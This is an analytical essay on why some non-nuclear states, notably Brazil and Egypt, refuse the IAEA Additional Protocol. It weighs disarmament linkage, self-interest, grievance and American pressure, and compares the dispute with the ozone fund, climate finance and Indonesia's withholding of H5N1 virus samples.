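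Each exporter can still impose the condition on its own. In 2012 only Australia explicitly required a protocol for any trade in nuclear equipment and materials, while the United States and some others in effect required one for new trade agreements. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a paper by eleven mostly European states, still urged all countries to make the protocol a condition of new supply. But Russia and China are large exporters, and a buyer can avoid the condition as long as either will sell without it.

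### The exemption for India

India could buy very little under the 1992 requirement for safeguards on all nuclear facilities, because it had refused to join the NPT and kept much of its nuclear industry closed to inspectors. In 2005 the United States offered to help lift this restriction. India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and left several reactors outside inspection. In September 2008 the Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement, and India and the United States signed a cooperation agreement the following month.

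To many treaty members, India's exemption looked like a reward for staying out of the treaty. A non-nuclear party has to open all its nuclear material to inspection before it can buy a reactor, while India opens only the facilities it chooses to call civilian. Critics also said that India could run its power stations on imported uranium and save its own for weapons. The suppliers had formed their group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test.

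Egypt's UN ambassador, Maged Abdelaziz, complained on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement in April 2010 that "States outside the treaty are reaping the benefits of the treaty". *Egypt is NPT'ed* (2010), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, quotes him and takes this as a reference to the American deal with India, though he also complained about Israel and Pakistan.

Supporters of the exemption answer that India was not going to disarm whatever the suppliers did, and that inspectors gained access to reactors they could not visit before. That access is a real benefit, but it doesn't help a government explain at home why it accepted stricter terms than India and gave up nuclear weapons as well.

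The non-aligned parties object to export controls on treaty members, but they want tighter controls on states outside the treaty. In their 2026 statement, they called for a "total and complete prohibition" on nuclear transfers to non-members whose facilities are not under safeguards. They think the suppliers have been too lenient with non-members.

Brazil, Argentina and South Africa all belonged to the Suppliers Group in 2008, and any of them could have stopped the exemption, but none did. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to resist, and they gave way under heavy American pressure. A veto is therefore less useful than it seems when using it would anger a powerful ally or trading partner. Three years later, Brazil used its influence to protect its own access, but not to defend the principle that treaty members should get better terms than outsiders.

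Pakistan has long complained that India received special treatment. Pakistan has no exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, but China has built reactors there anyway. China says it promised them before it joined the group in 2004, a claim other members dispute.

| Buyer | Reactors and fuel | Enrichment and reprocessing technology |
|---|---|---|
| NPT party with a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, such as South Africa | Allowed | Allowed if it meets the other criteria |
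| Brazil and Argentina | Allowed | Allowed if they meet the other criteria, with ABACC in place of a protocol |
| NPT party with a comprehensive agreement only, such as Egypt | Allowed | Not allowed |
| India | Allowed for facilities under safeguards | Disputed, because the 2011 criteria require NPT membership |
| Pakistan | Not allowed | Not allowed |

### Fuel banks as a substitute for enrichment

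Exporters have also tried to reduce the demand for enrichment plants. A country with power reactors may fear that a foreign supplier will cut off its fuel in a political quarrel, which gives it a legitimate reason to enrich uranium itself. To address that fear, a fuel bank holds a reserve of low-enriched uranium that a country can buy at the market price if it loses its normal supply for political reasons.

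Many developing countries suspected that they would have to give up enrichment in return for fuel. They had some reason to, since Bush's 2004 plan offered reliable fuel to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Abdelaziz listed a UN fuel bank among the Western-backed proposals that the Non-Aligned Movement opposed in 2010.

In the same speech, less than two weeks after the United States and Russia signed New START, he said that non-nuclear states would not accept more obligations "each time there is progress in disarmament". This is hard to reconcile with Brazil's 2008 wording of linkage, under which progress on disarmament was supposed to make new obligations acceptable.

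The objectors had less power over fuel banks than over the suppliers' guidelines, because the IAEA's Board can decide by vote, without consensus. In November 2009 it approved a Russian fuel reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, although eight members voted against it, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa. In December 2010 it approved an IAEA-owned bank by 28 votes to none, with Argentina, Brazil and South Africa abstaining. The objectors had feared that countries would have to give up enrichment in exchange for fuel, but the Board specified that the bank would not diminish any country's right to build its own enrichment plants. A country needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement to buy from the bank, but not an Additional Protocol.

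The IAEA's bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2017 and holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to load one large reactor. It offers some insurance against a cut-off in supply but does little for a government that wants enrichment for industrial or military reasons, as Brazil does for its submarine. In May 2026 the non-aligned parties were still urging caution about fuel guarantees. They also insisted that any decision on multilateral approaches to the fuel cycle be made by consensus, which would give each of them a veto like Brazil's among the suppliers.

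### Vetoes, protests and other sellers

The Suppliers Group makes and removes rules by consensus, so one member can block a new rule but can't remove an old one alone. As a member, China helped keep India out when India applied to join in 2016, but it has taken its broader complaints about export controls to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly has adopted Chinese resolutions on access to technology for peaceful uses, which don't oblige any exporter to sell. Maletta and colleagues report that these resolutions passed in 2021, 2022 and 2024, with growing support.

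Membership also gives developing countries less formal ways to influence the rules. Argentina and Brazil have both chaired the Suppliers Group in recent years and used the position to argue that security rules should take account of countries' industrial development.

States outside the group have had more influence over the wording of NPT documents, which also require consensus. In 1990 a review conference committee mentioned the Zangger Committee by name and urged all states to adopt its requirements. In 2000 the parties could not agree on a text that named it, and instead asked that supplier groups be transparent and not hamper peaceful nuclear energy.

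In May 2026 Cameroon went much further, proposing that any national or multilateral measure limiting access to nuclear technology would have to be justified under the treaty and reviewed periodically by the parties. This would have given buyers a formal role in judging the suppliers' rules. Canada objected even to milder language in the draft about eliminating "undue constraints", and Norway did not want the text to imply that export controls were a barrier. The conference ended without a document, which left the suppliers' rules as they were.

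Buying elsewhere has worked better than protest, at least for reactors. Egypt can buy its El Dabaa reactors from Russia, a member of the Suppliers Group, partly because Brazil and other objectors inside the group kept the protocol from becoming a condition of all nuclear trade. Egypt had no vote in that decision. Enrichment technology would be much harder for it to buy, because the 2011 rule covers nearly every country that could legally sell it. To get an enrichment plant without signing a protocol, Egypt would probably have to develop the technology itself, as Brazil did.

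## Is slow disarmament the real reason for refusal?

Slow disarmament is probably not the main reason the most important holdouts refuse new obligations, though it may be one of several. Brazil, Egypt and the other main holdouts did not sign the Additional Protocol after the United States and Russia agreed on new cuts in 2010. More than two dozen other states have brought protocols into force since April 2012, while talks on further cuts made no progress. But both sides tend to overstate the evidence. The best-known statistical study looked at whether states sought nuclear weapons or helped to stop others from doing so, and did not cover the protocol. The nuclear powers have also never disarmed far enough to test the holdouts' argument properly.

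### Explanations for refusal

By 2010, scholars and policymakers had nearly agreed that slow disarmament was to blame for these refusals, Grotto reported in *Why Do States That Oppose Nuclear Proliferation Resist New Nonproliferation Obligations?* (2010). He argues that this view depends mainly on an idea about norms. A government may have no fear of an American or Russian nuclear attack and still refuse stricter inspections because of what accepting them would symbolise. In the record of a 2012 House Armed Services Committee hearing, *Nonproliferation and Disarmament* (2013), Thomas Graham, President Clinton's arms control envoy when the parties made the NPT permanent, described the treaty's non-nuclear members as making themselves "militarily permanently second class". A government that sees its membership this way could see each new inspection as confirming its lower rank.

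Grotto compares the symbolic explanation with others and concludes that some progress on disarmament may be necessary to win certain countries over, but will not be enough if they still have security or economic concerns about the new obligation. Disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states would not remove Egypt's worry about Israel, which is a security concern, or Brazil's wish to protect its centrifuge designs, which is partly an economic one.

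Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, sorted the arguments for and against a link between the two into five groups: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. His Belfer Center policy brief on the same research, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, also separates direct links from indirect ones. In a direct link, a nuclear power's weapons prompt another country to seek its own. Indian elites often cite China's arsenal as a reason India needed the bomb. In an indirect link, states that feel cheated stop helping to enforce the rules, which makes it easier for others to break them. Refusing the protocol is an example of an indirect link. Brazil's refusal to sign weakens the case for making the protocol universal, though it does not move Brazil closer to a bomb.

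Knopf considers fairness the most powerful reason to expect a link between disarmament and cooperation on nonproliferation. Psychology research shows that people who believe they have been treated unfairly can react strongly, and he suggests that governments may likewise withhold cooperation even when it would serve their interests. This is plausible, but ministries, the nuclear industry and often the navy influence a government's decision on inspections, and some of them will care more about what inspectors would see than about Article VI.

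On balance, Knopf expects signs of commitment to disarmament to strengthen support for nonproliferation, but only modestly. He reasons partly that each side's arguments hold in some cases and fail in others, so some link probably exists. This is a good argument against the view that there is never a link, but it does not show how strong the link is or whether it applies to the few states that still refuse the protocol.

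### A model of three refusals

A small model can make the difference between these motives exact. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not describe any real country. Suppose a government compares two values:

value of accepting = a − f

value of withholding = q × V

Here *a* is what the state itself gains from the new obligation, such as reassured neighbours and easier trade, minus the paperwork and lost secrecy, and *f* is the downside of accepting terms it considers unfair. *q* is how much withholding consent raises the chance that the nuclear powers take a disarmament step, and *V* is what that step would be worth to the state. The state refuses whenever withholding consent is worth more to it than accepting.

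A bargaining state would gain from the protocol (a = 2) and doesn't mind the unfairness (f = 0), but it values a disarmament step at 100. It should withhold only if *q* is above 2 percent, because 2 percent of 100 equals the 2 it would gain from the protocol. A self-interested state would lose from the protocol (a = −3), perhaps because it has an enrichment plant to protect, so it refuses even if it has no hope of influencing anyone. An aggrieved state would gain from the protocol (a = 2) but finds the terms so unfair (f = 5) that accepting is worth −3 overall. It also refuses with no hope of influence, and will keep refusing until progress on disarmament brings *f* below 2.

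| State | Value of accepting | Value of withholding | If disarmament advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining (a = 2, f = 0, V = 100, q = 5%) | 2 | 5 | Signs once it has the step it wanted |
| Self-interested (a = −3, f = 0, q = 0) | −3 | 0 | Still refuses |
| Aggrieved (a = 2, f = 5, q = 0) | −3 | 0 | Signs once f falls below 2 |

While disarmament is stalled, all three states look the same from outside, because they all refuse and can all make the same complaint about Article VI. The self-interested state has every reason to make it, since objecting to broken promises sounds better than admitting a wish to keep inspectors out. The three begin to behave differently only when the nuclear powers disarm.

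Even then, a little progress may show very little about why a state refuses. If a new treaty reduced the aggrieved state's *f* from 5 to 3, accepting would still be worth −1 and the state would still refuse. An observer could easily conclude that it had never cared about disarmament. A bargaining state might also hold out longer after a first success, because it would have more reason to think that withholding works.

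### Would disarmament unsettle American allies?

Some critics of linkage argue that disarmament would cause proliferation, an argument Knopf calls "reverse linkage". At the 2012 hearing, Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state, said that the traditional danger had come from wealthy, advanced countries that could easily build nuclear weapons but had not done so because they could rely on America's. Kori Schake, then at the Hoover Institution, warned against cutting to 300 deployed American warheads, a level she said some in the administration were considering. China had about 250 at the time, and she feared other countries would be tempted to match or overtake the United States.

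His answer comes from a research project he led on security guarantees. He reports that allies tended not to focus on the size of the American arsenal. They judged a guarantee by the quality of their relationship with Washington, the extent of defence cooperation, and whether they had channels for consultation. If that is right, the United States could safely make further cuts as long as it consulted its allies first. But the United States has had thousands of warheads since the 1950s, so the finding is less reassuring about cuts as deep as the one Schake described.

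Reverse linkage has little direct bearing on the protocol, because it concerns whether allies would seek nuclear weapons, and almost all the states that rely on an ally's weapons already have protocols. It affects the holdouts indirectly. If American officials believe that deep cuts would frighten Japan or South Korea, a refusal by Brazil is even less likely to persuade those officials to disarm, which lowers *q* in the model.

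### What the size of the American arsenal predicts

The main statistical test is *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (2016), by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, which uses data on the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011. Kroenig found no evidence that the arsenal's size affected whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave sensitive nuclear help to others, or how they voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. He concludes that security, economic and political interests explain these decisions, and that the American arsenal explains little.

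An earlier draft, which he submitted to the 2012 hearing, describes the tests in detail.

| Outcome in the 2012 draft | Data | Relationship with US arsenal size |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons | Non-nuclear states in each year, 1945–2000 | None that was statistically significant |
| Giving sensitive nuclear help | 65,263 yearly observations of pairs of suppliers and possible recipients, 1951–2000 | None that was statistically significant |
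| Security Council votes | 375 votes on 25 resolutions, 1945–2010 | None that was statistically significant |

For the first outcome, Kroenig estimated how various factors changed the chance that a country would begin exploring nuclear weapons, or go further, in a given year. Having a military rival and having a substantial industrial base each raised that chance. A larger American arsenal was associated with a slightly lower chance at all three stages, the opposite of what supporters of linkage would expect, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish that relationship.

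A few of Kroenig's additional tests did find a link between the size of the American arsenal and other states' behavior. American allies were more likely to explore nuclear weapons in years when the United States was cutting its arsenal, which gives the reverse argument some support. States outside American alliances were more likely to explore them when the arsenal was smaller, but this result did not hold up when the arsenal was measured in other ways. After 1968, states were also less likely to supply sensitive technology when the arsenal was larger. Kroenig ran dozens of tests, so a few such results could have appeared by chance.

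The study did not measure whether states adopted the Additional Protocol, which is a more basic limitation for anyone interested in Brazil or Egypt. A country can refuse the protocol without exploring a weapon or selling centrifuges. The closest measure is Security Council votes, which show whether a state will help enforce the rules, but only the council's fifteen members can vote at any one time. Kroenig acknowledged in the draft that his measures might be too crude to capture effects on norms and diplomacy, though he thought these effects mattered less than whether weapons spread. That is a reasonable priority for American defence policy, but the dispute over the protocol is largely about diplomacy.

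Arsenal size is also an awkward measure of the grievance. It has a single value each year, so it can't explain why Indonesia accepted a protocol in 1999 while Egypt refused one. Before 1970, Article VI was not in force, so a large arsenal could not violate it. Kroenig lists only nine countries besides the United States that had acquired nuclear weapons by 2010, and a modest influence is hard to detect in so few decisions. He wrote in the draft that his results could not prove that no association exists.

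The draft counts every country with a formal American defence pact as under the "nuclear umbrella", including 32 Latin American parties to a 1947 treaty. Brazil and Argentina therefore appear among the four American allies that decided to pursue nuclear weapons, although Brazil's government says that no ally's nuclear weapons protect the country. With so few cases, how these two countries are classified could make a real difference to any conclusion about American allies.

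In a later study, *Country Nuclear Arsenal Size Linked to Nonproliferation*, Kuhnheim (2017) widened the measure of nuclear arsenals to include those of Russia, China and Pakistan, and examined each country's effect separately as well as that of the group. This addresses a weakness in Kroenig's approach, since Article VI applies to Russia and China as much as to the United States. Pakistan is an odd choice for testing the effect of a broken promise to disarm, because it never joined the treaty. Kuhnheim again measured whether states explored or pursued nuclear weapons or supplied sensitive technology, so the results can't show why states refuse inspections either.

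### The test of the Obama years

President Barack Obama's first term offers a more direct test, because his administration tried to win support for nonproliferation by doing more on disarmament. In Prague in April 2009, Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. A year later, his administration published a policy review that reduced the role of nuclear weapons in American strategy and promised not to use them against non-nuclear states that were complying with their nonproliferation duties. The same month, the United States and Russia signed New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. If slow disarmament was holding countries back, at least some of them should have become more cooperative.

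The atmosphere certainly improved. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, summarised the evidence in written testimony for the 2012 hearing. He cited Harald Müller's analysis of speeches at the 2010 review conference, where Müller had served on the German delegation. Every state in the analysis except Iran spoke well of New START, and only Iran and Cuba criticised Obama's nuclear initiatives. When Iran tried to obstruct the conference in its third week, the head of the Egyptian delegation restrained Iran in a heated meeting of the Non-Aligned Movement. Egypt and Brazil then apparently helped to persuade Iran to accept the final document.

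This was real cooperation by two of the main holdouts, and the previous conference, in 2005, had failed. But Egypt also obtained the promise of a conference on the Middle East zone, which Sagan describes as its condition for cooperating. He believes that Brazil, South Africa and others would still have rejected the document if American nuclear policy had not changed. He may be right, but the document only encouraged states to sign the protocol, so Brazil could accept the document without signing the protocol.

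Indonesia, a leading non-aligned state, provides better evidence because it publicly connected a new commitment of its own with progress by the nuclear powers. At the same conference, its foreign minister, Marty Natalegawa, welcomed New START and parts of the American policy review. He then announced that Indonesia wished to contribute to this positive mood and would begin ratifying the nuclear test ban treaty. Its parliament approved the treaty within two years, in December 2011.

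Unlike the Additional Protocol, however, the test ban applies equally to states with and without nuclear weapons. Indonesia also had no testing programme to give up, and it had accepted the protocol eleven years earlier, before New START could have influenced it. Its decision on the test ban shows that disarmament can encourage a willing state to do more, but a state with an enrichment plant or a regional rival might not respond in the same way.

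Sagan also counted the 2011 agreement on enrichment exports as a success, and praised Brazil and South Africa for cooperating more than before. Brazil's role is weak evidence for his argument, because Brazil agreed to the new rule only after the Nuclear Suppliers Group had added an exception that spared it from signing a protocol. Its cooperation shows that a government will accept a stricter rule that accommodates its position, whether or not anyone disarms.

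The main holdouts did not change their position on the protocol itself. New START came into force in February 2011, and the United States and Russia carried out its cuts, yet Brazil, Egypt and several others still had not signed the protocol by the end of 2025. Other states kept joining, but it is hard to credit New START for that, because states had been bringing protocols into force since the late 1990s and continued to do so long after Obama's disarmament efforts stalled.

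The Obama years are fairly good evidence that a modest step will not win over these governments, but weaker evidence about what a large one would do. The United States did not ratify the test ban, talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons remained blocked, and all five nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals. Egypt's main condition concerned Israel, which New START did not cover. In the model, an aggrieved state's *f* might have fallen somewhat and still been too high.

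### Can the disarmament argument be disproved?

Christopher Ford, an American nonproliferation envoy under George W. Bush, thinks the "credibility thesis" had already failed by 2010. This is his term for the belief that proliferation persists largely because the nuclear powers lack credibility on disarmament. In *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* (2010), he argued that that year's review conference went little further on nonproliferation than the one in 2000, and that its final document avoided the crisis over Iran. He attributed new sanctions on Iran to the country's own provocations and the discovery of its secret enrichment plant. Russia and China had no interest in abolishing nuclear weapons, so American speeches about abolition could hardly have won their votes for sanctions.

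Three years later, Ford found no change in developing countries' positions that he could attribute to Obama's policy. In *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"* (2013), he noted that the Non-Aligned Movement had recently endorsed Iran's broad reading of its treaty rights. He also pointed out that Müller himself credited American concessions on the Middle East, not disarmament, with producing the 2010 consensus. Ford is persuasive on this point. Sagan and Müller show that delegations were friendlier, but this did not lead the holdouts to accept anything new on inspections.

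Ford's longer history is less convincing. He observes that the United States cut its nuclear forces by more than three-quarters after the Cold War, while North Korea built a bomb, India and Pakistan became open nuclear rivals, and Iran advanced its programme. In *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* (2021), Adam Scheinman, Obama's NPT envoy from 2014, lists successes from the same period. South Africa dismantled its weapons, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet ones on their territory, and the IAEA created the Additional Protocol. Scheinman finds the record inconclusive because the 1990s can support either side, depending on which events one chooses, and because so few countries have ever built nuclear weapons. Ford himself grants that correlation need not imply causation.

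Ford's harder challenge is that no evidence could disprove the disarmament argument. Until the last warhead is gone, supporters can say that the nuclear powers have not done enough. Ford recalls senior diplomats from Brazil and South Africa telling him that past cuts had not earned cooperation because the United States had made them for the wrong reasons. He suspects that governments frame their demands this way so they never have to cooperate. The suspicion fits Brazil better than South Africa, which had accepted the protocol in 2002 and so was not using the complaint to avoid it.

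Knopf partly answers this objection. He argues that non-nuclear states judge compliance with Article VI less by the number of warheads than by whether a government's policies show that it means to rely less on nuclear weapons and eventually give them up. A country can retire thousands of old warheads while spending heavily on new ones it expects to keep for decades. On this view, Kroenig measured the wrong thing, and non-nuclear states could be sincere in their complaint even if large cuts did not impress them.

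To avoid Ford's trap, the complainants have to say in advance what would satisfy them. Knopf points to the 13 practical steps that all parties accepted in 2000, and says that American ratification of the test ban would be an especially strong signal. Both are specific enough to check. The United States has still not ratified the test ban, so the experiment he proposes has not been run. If it ratified and no holdout responded, his argument would look much weaker.

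But neither Brazil nor Egypt has offered to sign a protocol in return for American ratification, and Egypt hasn't ratified the test ban itself. An American president who pushed for ratification to win protocols would be risking political support for concessions that nobody has promised. There are other good reasons to ratify that don't depend on guessing the holdouts' motives, such as making it harder for India and Pakistan to resume testing.

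Ford's own case also has a weakness, because he treats the Obama years as a fair test of the credibility thesis while stressing how little American policy changed. By his account, New START made "only minor or notional reductions", and the administration kept modernising its weapons and refused to rule out using them first. If so, the test was weak. He is right that Obama's policy brought few nonproliferation gains, but this doesn't show that a much bolder policy would also have failed.

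### American pressure as another explanation

States may also accept new rules because a powerful country wants them to. The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in her book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) that most states support nonproliferation agreements largely because the United States spent decades persuading, rewarding and pressing them. On this account, a state's decision depends more on American effort and its ties to Washington than on the number of warheads. This would help explain why the protocol kept spreading in years when disarmament stalled.

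Some of the history fits. Scheinman credits American pressure with helping to stop secret nuclear programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s. The American nuclear deal with the United Arab Emirates and American training for small countries also fit.

Pressure, whether a reward for accepting or a penalty for refusing, adds *p* to the value of accepting, which becomes a + p − f. Without pressure, accepting was worth −3 to both the self-interested state and the aggrieved state, so each would sign for any *p* above 3. A signature won by pressure is therefore almost no evidence of why the state had been refusing. A patron could also obtain signatures without disarming at all if it applied enough pressure.

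American pressure explains acceptance better than refusal. Egypt has been an American partner since the late 1970s and still refuses the protocol, and American diplomats lobbied Argentina to accept it without success. Pressure can also backfire by making the terms look more unfair. The suppliers heard this objection when they considered requiring the protocol for all nuclear trade. Even where friendly states joined early, that does not prove that pressure caused it, because they may share Washington's interest in inspections and might have signed anyway.

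Other researchers doubt that any single cause explains refusal. *State Behavior and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Fields, 2014) describes support for nonproliferation as the product of a "complex, contingent decision calculus", in which governments consider trade, regional standing and other interests. One chapter covers the slow adoption of the protocol in the Middle East and North Africa. This approach suits holdouts as different as Brazil and Syria. But an explanation with so many factors can fit almost any decision after the fact, so it predicts little about who would sign if disarmament resumed.

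### Is refusal a bargaining position?

Scheinman doubts that disarmament reduces proliferation, but he writes that non-nuclear states withhold support for stronger rules as leverage to obtain commitments on disarmament. As a result, he says, sensible proposals have gone unadopted for years, including one to make the protocol the legal standard for inspections. Scheinman dealt with these governments as a diplomat, so his account deserves weight. But it describes how they use their refusal in negotiations and doesn't prove that they would sign if they got what they asked for.

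Bargaining over disarmament has worked before. In July 1993, two years before the conference that made the NPT permanent, Clinton announced that the United States would negotiate a test ban and continue its pause in testing. Non-nuclear states had wanted a test ban since the treaty began. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference, later wrote that some of the nuclear powers' initiatives "probably did help them to win votes". The non-nuclear states had a clear demand, the decision on extending the treaty had a fixed date, and the United States badly wanted the extension to be permanent.

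The protocol offers the holdouts none of these advantages. The nuclear powers mostly justify their new weapons by pointing to one another. A signature from Brazil would not change how the United States sees China's build-up. So refusal probably adds almost nothing to the chance of a disarmament step, and much less than the 2 percent that the bargaining state in the model needs.

A government that sincerely wants disarmament may even make it slightly less likely by refusing measures like the protocol. Sagan argues that such refusals make nuclear-armed states less willing to cut their arsenals, because those states fear that new nuclear powers will soon emerge. Some non-nuclear states are holding out for disarmament that some nuclear-weapon states are delaying until the rules are stricter.

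Experienced diplomats in Brasília and Cairo presumably know that refusing the protocol gives them little influence over American or Russian warheads. If they keep refusing, they are probably protecting something at home, objecting to the terms as unfair, or both. A state with both motives would be the hardest to win over. With *a* at −3 and *f* at 5, accepting is worth −8 to that state, and it would still be worth −3 if disarmament removed the whole grievance.

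## When has holding out for benefits worked?

Refusing new nuclear obligations has won states exemptions and softer wording, but no disarmament step that anyone can trace to the refusal. Brazil and Argentina won an exception to the 2011 rule on enrichment exports, and objectors secured the 2010 statement that signing an Additional Protocol is a "sovereign decision". The closest case to a disarmament success is the American decision in 1993 to negotiate a test ban, but that came four years before the Additional Protocol existed, so refusing the protocol could not have caused it.

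Developing countries have done better in some environmental and health negotiations, where they held out for money, technology and medicines. One of these disputes produced a fund that has paid out billions of dollars, and another produced a promise that rich countries fulfilled two years late.

### The ozone fund

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans all used CFCs. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) reports that developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but consumed 88 percent of the CFCs. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and a vague promise of help. China and India stayed out, insisting that industrialised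 countries pay the whole extra cost of switching to substitutes.

China and India used few CFCs at the time, but their consumption was growing quickly. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) cites an estimate by the environmental group Friends of the Earth that the two countries would account for a third of world consumption by 2008. With that growth, cuts in Europe and America would have achieved much less.

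In June 1990 the protocol's members met in London and agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. The UN Environment Programme's official record, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), shows that they closely tied the money to new members. The fund would start with $160 million for three years and could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

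The fund had to meet "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of giving up the chemicals minus any savings. A refrigerator factory that had to spend $1 million on new equipment but would then save $200,000 on materials might claim $800,000. An executive committee of seven developing and seven developed countries oversaw the spending. If they could not reach consensus, a decision needed two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so neither group could outvote the other.

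India's delegate said in London that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that she would recommend the new one to her government. China's delegate said much the same. Neither country joined immediately. In August the Indian government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that it had still not signed but that the fund was expected to cover the cost of switching (Rajya Sabha, 1990). A British minister reported that China announced it would join in June 1991, at a meeting that also raised the fund to $200 million (Hansard, 1991). India joined in 1992.

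The London changes also protected developing countries after they joined. Under UNEP's *Article 5*, the current text of the relevant clause, their compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and of technology transfer. A country that has taken all practicable steps, but cannot comply because the promised help fell short, may notify the protocol's secretariat. The other members must consider its case at their next meeting, and no one can start non-compliance proceedings against it in the meantime. The NPT has no such written linkage. Still, a dissatisfied government cannot simply stop complying, because it has to show that it tried, and the members decide together what happens next.

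Besides the money, trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993. They also planned to ban imports of products containing CFCs. DeSombre doubts that this threat would have been enough to make China and India join, because they could make their own CFCs and trade with other countries outside the protocol. Pfluger gives the threat more weight, especially for India, which disliked what its officials saw as "green imperialism" but wanted both the aid and continued access to markets. The bans probably mattered most to exporters such as China's refrigerator makers. Because the fund and the bans both encouraged countries to join, the case doesn't show that payment alone would have worked.

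The fund did finance projects, though some donors were slow to pay. France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands had fallen behind on their early contributions when members met in Copenhagen in 1992, according to India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, from the Indian charity Development Alternatives, put the cost of India's programme at about $1.6 billion and the money approved in the previous four years at $24 million. That compares a few years of funding with the cost of the whole programme, but it shows why recipients worried. By early 1999 donors had paid in more than $847 million for nearly 3,000 projects. By 2014 the total exceeded $3 billion, according to UNEP.

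Paying holdouts also created what DeSombre calls moral hazard. Developing countries could increase their use of the chemicals during the grace period and later claim money for giving them up. In 1996 China applied for funds to convert one plant making halons, the ozone-destroying chemicals in fire extinguishers, while it was building others. The executive committee eventually disallowed this kind of funding. In 1999 Malaysia said it would have to delay its phase-out until more money was available. In 2000 DeSombre was unsure whether the largest producers would ever stop, but they largely met the 2010 deadline for CFCs and halons. So the payments bought compliance, but the donors needed a committee willing to refuse bad claims.

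### Similar words in the climate convention

American officials had feared that the ozone fund would become a precedent, and the London text states that the fund does not prejudge arrangements on other environmental issues. Developing countries still used it as a precedent. Article 4(7) of the 1992 UN climate convention states that how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties" of their promises on finance and technology. DeSombre notes a nearly identical clause in that year's biodiversity convention.

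The climate clause has been much less useful than the ozone one. It has no procedure for a country to report that promised help has not arrived, and the convention gave developing countries few firm duties that they could suspend in response. The main dispute was over new duties. For years developing countries refused binding limits on their emissions, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should act first. The US Senate responded in 1997 by voting 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that limited American emissions without also setting limits for developing countries. Each side could then cite the other's refusal as a reason to wait.

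At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, conditional on "meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". By the OECD's count, they mobilised about $83 billion in 2020 and $90 billion in 2021, and first passed the target in 2022, two years late. Many recipients consider these totals inflated because they include private investment and count large loans at face value.

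The 2015 Paris Agreement requires every country to submit a climate plan, and many developing countries made part of theirs conditional on foreign support. This is milder than refusing to join, because a government carries out some measures regardless and offers more if others help pay for them. Setting these conditions has not given developing countries much power over the amount of support. They had asked for $1.3 trillion a year, but in 2024 developed countries agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035.

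The amount of money involved explains much of the difference between the two cases. The ozone fund's first budget was about $53 million a year, of which the United States paid $13 million. The climate pledge was nearly 1,900 times larger. CFCs also came from a limited number of industrial processes, and some of the companies that made them were developing substitutes. DeSombre writes that these companies stood to gain from rules that created overseas demand for their new products. Carbon dioxide comes from most of the economy, and oil and coal producers had no comparable replacement to sell.

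### Indonesia's virus samples

Indonesia had something more immediate to withhold, its samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus. By February 2007 the virus had infected 81 people there and killed 63 of them, more deaths than in any other country, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Health officials feared that it would begin to spread easily between people and cause a pandemic. For decades, countries had sent influenza samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories identified new strains and passed samples to vaccine makers.

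At the end of 2006, Indonesia decided to stop sending its H5N1 samples to WHO. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without the government's permission, and WHO acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of samples from its network. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) describes the government's complaint that poor countries gave away the viruses and then could not afford the products made from them. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had also tried to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu and found that rich countries with no human cases had already bought the supply.

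Indonesia wanted a say over how its samples were used and a share of the benefits. According to The Jakarta Post (2008), it offered samples only to recipients who would sign a contract, share benefits and not use the samples commercially. Fidler finds Indonesia's legal position plausible at the time it stopped sharing, because no treaty required countries to share samples. The United States argued that new health regulations, due to take effect in June 2007, did require sharing samples, although the regulations mention only "public health information". The dispute resembles the one over the Additional Protocol, in which supporters of stricter inspections argue that an older, general promise already covers those inspections.

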